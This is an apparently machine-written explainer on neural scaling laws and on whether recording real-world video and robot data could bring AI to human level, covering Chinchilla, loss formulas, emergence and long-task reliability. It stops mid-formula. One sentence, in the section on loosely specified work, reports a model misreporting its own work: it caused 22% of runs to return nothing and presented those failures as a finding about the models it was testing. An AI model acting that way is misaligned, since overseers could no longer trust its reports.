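# Scaling laws and whether collecting more real-world data will lead to human-level AI

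## What the question is and what it takes to follow it

Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a machine-learning model's error in predicting data falls as the model, its training data and the computing used to train it all grow. The error follows a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Much of the evidence comes from language models, which learn from text, and the supply of human-written text is running short. One proposed remedy is to record the physical world instead, using street cameras, head-mounted cameras, robots and cars. Part of the appeal is the comparison with a child, who learns to talk and reason from far fewer words than a language model but takes in a great deal of sight, sound and touch. Whether enough such recordings would bring AI to human level depends on what "human level" means, what today's systems still cannot do, and which recordings people have in mind.

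### How a model learns by predicting

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The function's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the training loop. A program feeds the model part of a passage, compares the model's prediction with what comes next in the passage, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Gradient descent is the usual method for calculating these changes. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in the passage, and the program can make many examples from one passage by cutting it off at different points.

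The loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen. For language models, the standard measure of error depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, its loss on the token is about 0.69. The loss is about 2.3 at a probability of one tenth, and zero at a probability of one.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of this process. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens, and Potter puts the figure for the biggest current models at tens of trillions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Developers then add further stages, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model generates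 its own training data by attempting tasks and the training program rewards success.

A scaling law turns this into a forecast. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0, of which 2.0 is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose each tenfold increase in data, with the model growing to match, removes a fifth of the remaining reducible loss. Three such increases lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.8, then 2.64, then about 2.51. The gains are reliable, which is why companies have been willing to pay for them in advance, but each one takes ten times as much data as the last and lowers the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss takes slightly more than a thousandfold increase in data. The law forecasts only loss, so how much a drop of 0.1 adds to a model's skill at legal work or plumbing has to be measured separately.

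### What counts as human-level AI

Most of this literature uses "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing, and neither has an agreed definition. For a question about real-world data, the disagreement that matters most is whether the system must be competent at physical tasks.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (2023) sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system above everyone. In the version of the framework in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the tasks that make a system "general" are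 non-physical and include learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical ability would make a system more general but isn't required.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades from the statistics of human ability tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition leaves out motor skill and touch because it is meant to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". But seeing and hearing are two of the ten abilities, so video could in principle raise a system's score without a robot.

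*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), falls somewhere in between. It lists ten faculties that a system should match and proposes comparing the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The list includes motor control as one of several ways of producing output, along with speech and computer control. The paper mentions touch, smell and the sense of temperature as possibly useful but doesn't discuss them in detail. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in remarks that The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026.

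Roboticists have a more demanding standard for human-level AI. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a "Physical AGI" that can apply its skills in conditions it wasn't prepared for, including new objects, tools, scenes and bodies. A chatbot could meet the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues and still fail this one completely.

### The gap in December 2026

Under narrower definitions of human-level AI, current models are now close enough that whether they qualify is debatable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's latest public model "almost" AGI, judging it against most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Mollick notes that this standard excludes the physical world and most actual jobs.

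The models are strongest at mathematics and code. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment. The ARC score depends a good deal on the test set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Even the lower score is far above those of March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%. In software engineering, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the combined index in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

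Results are worse when the task is loosely specified. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary work from their employer, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have sent all of that work back for revision if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), covered newer models and again found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

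Results on paid freelance work are similar but are improving faster. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best success rate on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. That rate is still low, but it rose sixfold in nine months, so it would be unwise to assume that open-ended work is out of AI's reach.

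Manual work is the weakest area. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models that handle both images and text. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, such as working out the steps of a household procedure, but only 41.8% of the manipulation tasks, in which it had to control a robot's arm and gripper. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best manipulation score, at 47.8%. When models failed, they typically completed the early steps but then lost hold of the object, chose the wrong place to put it, or stopped before the job was done.

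Programs built for robots do not obviously do better than these general models on hard tasks, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *ManipScope* (2026) tested twelve robot policies, programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, on 48 tasks at three levels. The best success rate was 67% at the first level, 44% at the second and 26% at the third. In the simulated tasks of *X2Real* (2026), policies often had near-zero success at plugging in a charger or turning a screw, even when they completed part of the task. Simulators leave out much of the friction and sensor noise of real contact. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds 18 tasks on physical robots to its simulated ones, and it describes current policies as fragile outside the controlled conditions they learned in.

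At the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet no robot can reliably carry a laundry basket to the machine, sort the clothes, hang them up, fold them and iron them, as the roboticist Wai-keung Fung writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Laundry is harder because clothes, unlike a running track, change shape whenever anyone touches them. Even so, a company in San Francisco now offers home cleaning by humanoid robot, as Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. A service on sale is better evidence than a video, but it is hard to say how much better without figures for how often a person has to step in.

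### Four kinds of real-world data

People who propose to train on "the real world" can mean quite different recordings. These recordings differ mostly in how much information they contain about actions.

Passive video, such as films, clips and security footage, is the plentiful kind of real-world data. A model can learn from it much as it learns from text, by predicting what comes next or filling in a missing part. But a video of somebody lifting a cup does not show how hard the fingers pressed, or what would have happened if they had closed a centimetre to the left.

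Egocentric video is filmed from the viewpoint of the person acting, usually with a camera worn on the head. The hands are in view and the picture moves as the wearer looks around, which is closer to what a robot's own cameras would see. The video still doesn't record forces or muscle commands.

Recordings that include actions fill that gap. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images, the robot's state and its movements. A model then learns to predict the next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles, from the images and state at one moment. This is the same method used to train models on text, with movements in place of words. Driving logs also work this way, because they pair camera images with steering and braking. The data suits the machine well because it was recorded on that machine, but it is expensive to collect, since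 every hour takes a robot and a person. The operator also often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be usable. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, but a movement that works for a fixed arm may tip a humanoid over.

Data from a machine's own trials adds the consequences of its choices, including mistakes that no competent human would demonstrate. Reinforcement learning in the physical world uses this data. It cannot be collected in advance, because which trials are useful depends on what the machine can already do. Each trial also takes time and wears the hardware.

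### Three claims that need separate evidence

"More real-world data will help" can also mean three things. The physical-skill claim is that such data will keep improving how AI perceives and acts in the physical world. The transfer claim is that it will also improve reasoning and understanding in other areas. For example, a model trained on many videos of pouring and stacking would get better at planning an experiment. The sufficiency claim is that, with present methods, collecting enough of this data is all that is needed to reach human-level AI.

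The sufficiency claim resembles a well-known hypothesis by the writer Gwern. In a 2020 essay that Potter quotes, Gwern argued that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences at a (currently) unreachable scale". This hypothesis is broader because it relies on larger models and more computing as much as on data, and the experiences need not be recordings of the physical world, so someone could accept all of it and still think that head-mounted cameras are a bad investment.

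Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If robots fold shirts better as their makers collect more demonstrations, that supports the physical-skill claim but not the other two. To test transfer, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on real-world data, using tasks with no physical content. Equal scores would be evidence against transfer, but not against the physical-skill claim.

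The claim that more data is sufficient is the hardest to support. Performance must not only improve with data but reach human level with an amount that someone could collect, and this must hold for every ability in which AI falls short of humans. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory is a reason to doubt that it holds for every ability. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from what they are given in a session, and it is not obvious why a bigger training set would change that.

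The definition of human-level AI also affects what real-world data must achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition, so under it the data can help directly with seeing and hearing but must help with almost everything else through transfer. A definition that includes physical skills requires both that transfer and a robot that can do the laundry.

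## Experiments on text: what more data and larger models buy

Researchers have studied the effect of scale more thoroughly for text than for any other kind of data, and the case for collecting more real-world data relies heavily on the text results. Those results show how far prediction error falls much more clearly than they show how much skill a model gains from each reduction.

### How researchers measured the curves

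Before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers looked for progress in new architectures (ways of arranging the calculations inside a model). In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu concentrated on the amount of data instead. They divided large datasets from machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into random subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, until the largest held hundreds of times as much data as the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The work used about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips, though the models were tiny by current standards, with the speech models having between 95,000 and 193 million parameters.

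The error followed a power law in all four fields. The fitted exponents mean that doubling the data cut the error by about 4% for predicting words, 8% for translation, and 19% for both images and speech. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the team measured error differently in different fields. Still, they give no reason to expect video or robot data to follow the curve for text. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

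The power law did not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected that, with enough data, the error would level off at a floor set by mislabelled examples and inherent unpredictability, but none of their real datasets was large enough to reach it. A model could also be too small to benefit from more data. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. Making use of a much larger collection of recordings therefore requires a larger model as well.

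In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied the transformer, the architecture behind most language models today. The OpenAI-led team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute when neither of the other two limited performance. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowered it by about 6%. Whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made hardly any difference. Larger models were also more sample-efficient, meaning they needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

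### How to split a computing budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the model's size must halve the training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. By their estimate, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with a thousand times the compute would build a model about 155 times larger and train it on only 6.5 times as much text. If that were right, running out of text would not be a concern for a long time. Several laboratories took this approach, and between 2020 and 2022 the largest models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while most were still trained on around 300 billion tokens.

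Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best split in three ways:

- They took the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
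- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the results.

The three estimates of the exponent relating the best model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so a thousand times the compute calls for roughly 32 times as much of each. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter.

To test the idea, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier language model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The team acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale, but it made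 the supply of data look like a much more pressing problem. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on about 216 trillion.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and much of the final improvement comes then. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, about 130 billion tokens long, and measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than shorter runs with a completed schedule would have reached. The gap was largest for large models stopped early, so small models looked better than they should have at small compute budgets, and the best model size seemed to grow too quickly with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues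 also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

Later work suggests that the schedule was not the main cause. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed the differences in method one at a time. Their starting exponent for model size was close to 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70, correcting the warm-up (the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises) lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer settings lowered it to 0.52. They made all of these changes without lowering the learning rate at the end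 of training.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the token tables, which makes little difference for a large model but greatly understates the size of a small one. One of the small models in the 2020 study had about 400,000 parameters by this count and another 6.4 million in its main token table.

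The Hoffmann advice has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its findings. But developers often depart from the advice on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and the rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, which further increases the demand for data.

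### The formula for the loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and it would remain even if the model had unlimited text to learn from. The term B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink, and A and B set how large they are to begin with.

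E is irreducible only for a predictor given the same input as the model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, and that some of the remaining uncertainty would disappear if the model had more context. For example, a transcript of two people cooking might leave it unclear what "that one" refers to, while a video of the scene would show it. More transcripts would not resolve that ambiguity. The example doesn't show whether the video would make the model better at other tasks.

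The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the formula again to 240 of the training runs. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the results too much. The old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The new ones agree with it:

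L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The size and data terms are then each about 0.032, and the total loss is about 1.881, nearly all of it irreducible. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps doubling the data without changing the model's size.

| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss | Fall in loss from this doubling |
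|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.0316 | 1.8811 | |
| 30 trillion | 0.0245 | 1.8740 | 0.0071 |
| 60 trillion | 0.0190 | 1.8685 | 0.0055 |
| 120 trillion | 0.0148 | 1.8643 | 0.0043 |

Each doubling of the data removes about 22% of the remaining data term. To halve the term, the developer needs about 6.7 times as much data, or 100 trillion tokens. Even unlimited text would lower the loss by only 0.032, because the other two terms would not change.

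These figures extrapolate far beyond the fitted experiments. The model in the example is about 60 times larger than the largest one in those experiments, and the dataset is 30 times larger. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, as large as the whole data term. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the data term would be 0.072, and halving it would take 11 times the data. So the general shape of the curve is much more trustworthy than its values to the third decimal place. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects problems in estimating scaling laws with the "Rashomon effect", a statistician's name for quite different models fitting the same data about equally well.

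The formula also assumes that every token is new, but repeated text improves a model less than new text does. Its constants were fitted to one laboratory's mixture of text, so replacing D with hours of video wouldn't give a meaningful answer. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data for other kinds of data, but they hadn't tested it. They also suspected that larger datasets would help only if the data was high quality.

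The evidence for the curve is better at moderate scale. Marin, a project that publishes its models and training records, registered a forecast before training the largest model in its Delphi series, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the forecast, based on smaller runs with 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss. Because the forecast came first, nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit the result, so it is more convincing than most published fits. But the run used only about a third of GPT-3's compute. The trillion-parameter example above would take roughly 900 times as much compute as Marin's run, and the companies that train at such scales rarely publish their curves.

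### How bad the diminishing returns are

Each doubling of the training data cuts the data term by the same fraction, so each successive doubling lowers the loss by less. According to the refitted formula, doubling GPT-3's 300 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.030. Doubling 15 trillion tokens lowers it by less than a quarter of that and requires 50 times as many additional tokens.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, are much more pessimistic. Using the exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, rounded up to 0.1, they calculated that cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 for compute, it would take 10²⁰ times the computing power. Physicists complain that Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling, needs 100 times the work for the same improvement. Coveney and Succi conclude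 that scaling up cannot make language models reliable enough for science.

The weak point is that the Kaplan formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off before reaching zero, but they left this out of their fitted equations. Once E is in the formula, a loss of 1.88 cannot be cut to a tenth, because 1.82 of it comes from the unpredictability of the text. The part that data can remove shrinks much faster than an exponent of 0.1 suggests. Reducing the data term to a tenth takes about 540 times the data, which is still a lot but far less than ten billion times.

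Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) replied to this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They accept that the exponent is about one third when the formula includes a floor, but show that even a fairly low floor soon dominates, after which the total loss falls as slowly as the small exponents imply. Their arithmetic is correct but doesn't support their conclusion, because a low effective exponent of the total loss may mean either that scaling is failing or that there is hardly anything left to learn. In the worked example, this exponent with respect to data is about 0.006, far below any they criticize. It would be zero for a model that predicted text as well as is theoretically possible.

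Coveney and Succi's argument about cost is stronger. Developers already train on tens of trillions of tokens, so needing almost seven times as much data to halve one part of the loss is a serious problem. They also pointed to GPT-4.5, an unusually large OpenAI model from 2025. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and it improved mainly in writing and expressing empathy, with no substantial gains in mathematics or science. This was reasonable evidence about pretraining by itself, but a poor guide to later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which became very strong at mathematics. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning as well as scale, so those gains can't all be attributed to pretraining.

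Coveney and Succi themselves doubt that loss is a good measure of error. They call it a "pseudo-metric", because a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. If loss is only loosely related to usefulness, a slow but steady fall in loss doesn't show how fast usefulness is rising, or whether it is rising at all.

### From loss to abilities

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict or unimportant. The few that determine whether an answer is right barely affect the average.

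Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Small models score near zero or at chance on a task, but beyond a certain size the score rises sharply. *Emergence* (2025) mentions a list of 137 such "emergent abilities" that Wei and colleagues compiled. If these jumps are real, forecasts based on smaller models will miss them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument. If a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. At 70% per digit it will score 17%, and at 90% it will score 59%. Accuracy per digit has improved steadily, but the score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same kinds of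 task with measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

The choice of measure doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), measured how much probability models gave to the correct answers on MMLU and on C-Eval, a second multiple-choice test. This measure rises smoothly if the underlying skill does, but it began to rise only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists other tasks where changing the measure does not remove the jump, including modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

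One possible explanation is that easy and hard questions respond to scale in opposite ways. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six multiple-choice tests by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and then rose steadily. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. A flat score therefore shows neither that extra data is having no effect nor that a jump is coming.

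Forecasting a particular test score is harder than forecasting loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) showed a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score. In the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

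Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training text using a question-answering test called CoQA. Which collection seemed to produce better scores sooner depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. Scores on another test, CommonsenseQA, improved smoothly in one study and erratically in another, although both studies used several of the same training collections. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two research projects, which they note may share unknown biases. Some of the models had as few as 20 million parameters, and models that small may have little skill to measure on difficult tests.

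Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better forecasts under more controlled conditions in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. Earlier methods had usually predicted the loss first and then the score from the loss, so errors built up over the two steps. The Apple team predicted the scores directly from compute, by fitting a power law to the logarithm of accuracy. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, the forecasts were off by two percentage points on average across 12 tests. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly forecast GPT-4's average performance on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of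 the compute, though results on individual problems didn't always improve smoothly.

These findings are compatible because they cover different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mixture of training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed in their forecasts. They also left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, so the method can only extend an ability that has already begun to appear. Lourie and colleagues looked at what happens when the data or the set-up changes. Adding large amounts of video to a text model would be a change of that kind, and a much bigger one than swapping one collection of web pages for another, so we cannot tell from the text curves how it would affect a reasoning score.

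### Why small gains can matter on long tasks

Many useful jobs consist of a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy are worth far more on such jobs than short tests suggest. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can complete with success rate s is therefore about

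H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy, the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. The improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly show up on a short test, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. This could help explain why scores on short tests were levelling off while the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months.

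Under this formula, more data still brings diminishing returns. When accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. If the error rate fell with more data in the same way as the data term in the loss formula, which nobody has shown, each doubling of task length would take about 6.7 times the data. Halving the data term in the loss takes the same increase, but doubling the task length looks much more useful. Going from one hour of reliable work to two is useful, and going from one week to two is more useful still, whereas the matching falls in loss get smaller every time.

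Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task simple enough that planning and knowledge should not matter. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to be shrinking. The team chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

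The experiment also showed that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes this record contained, the more new ones the model made, and making the models larger did not fix this.

Models completed far more steps when they reasoned in writing before answering. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. Those models are from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. These comparisons support the idea that small improvements add up over a long task, but they don't show that more data is the best way to get those improvements,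 because none of them varied the amount of training data. R1 improved on V3 through further training and longer reasoning on top of the same pretrained model.

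## Theory: why error falls as a power law

The experiments on text measured how fast loss falls but didn't explain why it falls at that rate. An explanation might show what to expect from other kinds of data, such as video from head-mounted cameras. Most theories attribute the power law's exponent, which sets the rate, to the structure of the data, so each new kind of data would have its own exponent. A few recent theories attribute it to how language models store information and turn it into probabilities, in which case the kind of data would matter much less.

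### Filling in a surface

A photograph with a million pixels could vary in a million independent ways, but real photographs of cups differ mainly in a few, such as the angle, the lighting and the shape of the handle. The number of independent ways the examples really vary is the data's intrinsic dimension, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats the data as a d-dimensional surface that the model divides into small cells.

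Within each cell, the model makes a straight-line approximation. If the cells become half as wide, the approximation misses by only a quarter as much, because the true answer has less room to curve away from the line. The loss depends on the square of the miss, so it falls to a sixteenth. But halving the width in all d directions takes 2^d times as many cells, and the number of cells grows with the number of parameters, N. The reducible loss therefore follows

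L ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument from model size to data. With D training examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as 1/D^(1/d), so error again falls with an exponent of about 4/d.

Loss can therefore fall more slowly on richer data. If the data's dimension d is 8, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the reducible loss takes four times as many examples. If d is 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many. Recordings of one robot arm moving one part under fixed lights would have a low dimension, and recordings from thousands of kitchens would have a much higher one. The kitchen recordings may still be more useful, because a model trained only on the arm recordings learns nothing about kitchens.

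Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial tasks whose dimension they could control. They trained small networks to imitate a randomly generated "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs, and measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained networks. The exponent was close to 4/d in all these tasks, and also for simple classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

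The theory fit language much less well. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size implied a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. The mismatch is larger for the refitted text formula, which includes the floor that the theory requires, because its exponent of 0.35 implies a dimension between 11 and 12. Sharma and Kaplan had allowed for exponents above 4/d when the data has a simple hidden structure, so the text results don't refute their theory. But the theory then requires only that text have an exponent of at least 0.04, which is of little use for forecasting.

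They also studied tasks that split into independent parts. Networks that imitated the sum of a three-input function and a six-input function improved at the slower, six-input rate. If this holds for a model trained on text and video, the video could determine how slowly the combined loss falls, while the text loss falls as before.

### When the model is the bottleneck

Extra data can also reduce error in a way that doesn't depend on the shape of the data. A small model trained on plenty of examples has already learned nearly all it can hold, and more examples only average out the effects of chance in which ones were in the training set. Bahri and colleagues call this case "variance-limited". The gap between the model's loss and the best it could reach with unlimited data shrinks as 1/D, for any smooth loss and any dataset. They confirmed an exponent of about 1 on several image collections,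 using networks with around a thousand parameters.

In the opposite, "resolution-limited" case, the model is large enough but the examples are too far apart, and the exponent depends on the data and is usually well below 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both kinds of scaling occur in the same system, with the slow exponent for the scarce resource and the fast exponent for the plentiful one. So if a small robot model improves with an exponent near 1 as recordings are added, its makers should suspect that the model is too small before concluding that the recordings are unusually good.

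Bahri and colleagues also tested how changing the data affects the exponent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect, but merging the 100 categories of the related CIFAR-100 dataset into broader ones had no visible effect. How the images vary seems to matter more than the categories the model must assign them to. For ordinary image collections, though, they found the relation between the exponent and the measured dimension "less clear" than in artificial tasks.

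### Many skills, most of them rare

A different account drops geometry and treats learning as ticking items off a list. In Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), a model gets an item right if it has seen that item at least once and wrong otherwise. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) writes the resulting error after P examples as

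error = Σ f_k (1 − f_k)^P

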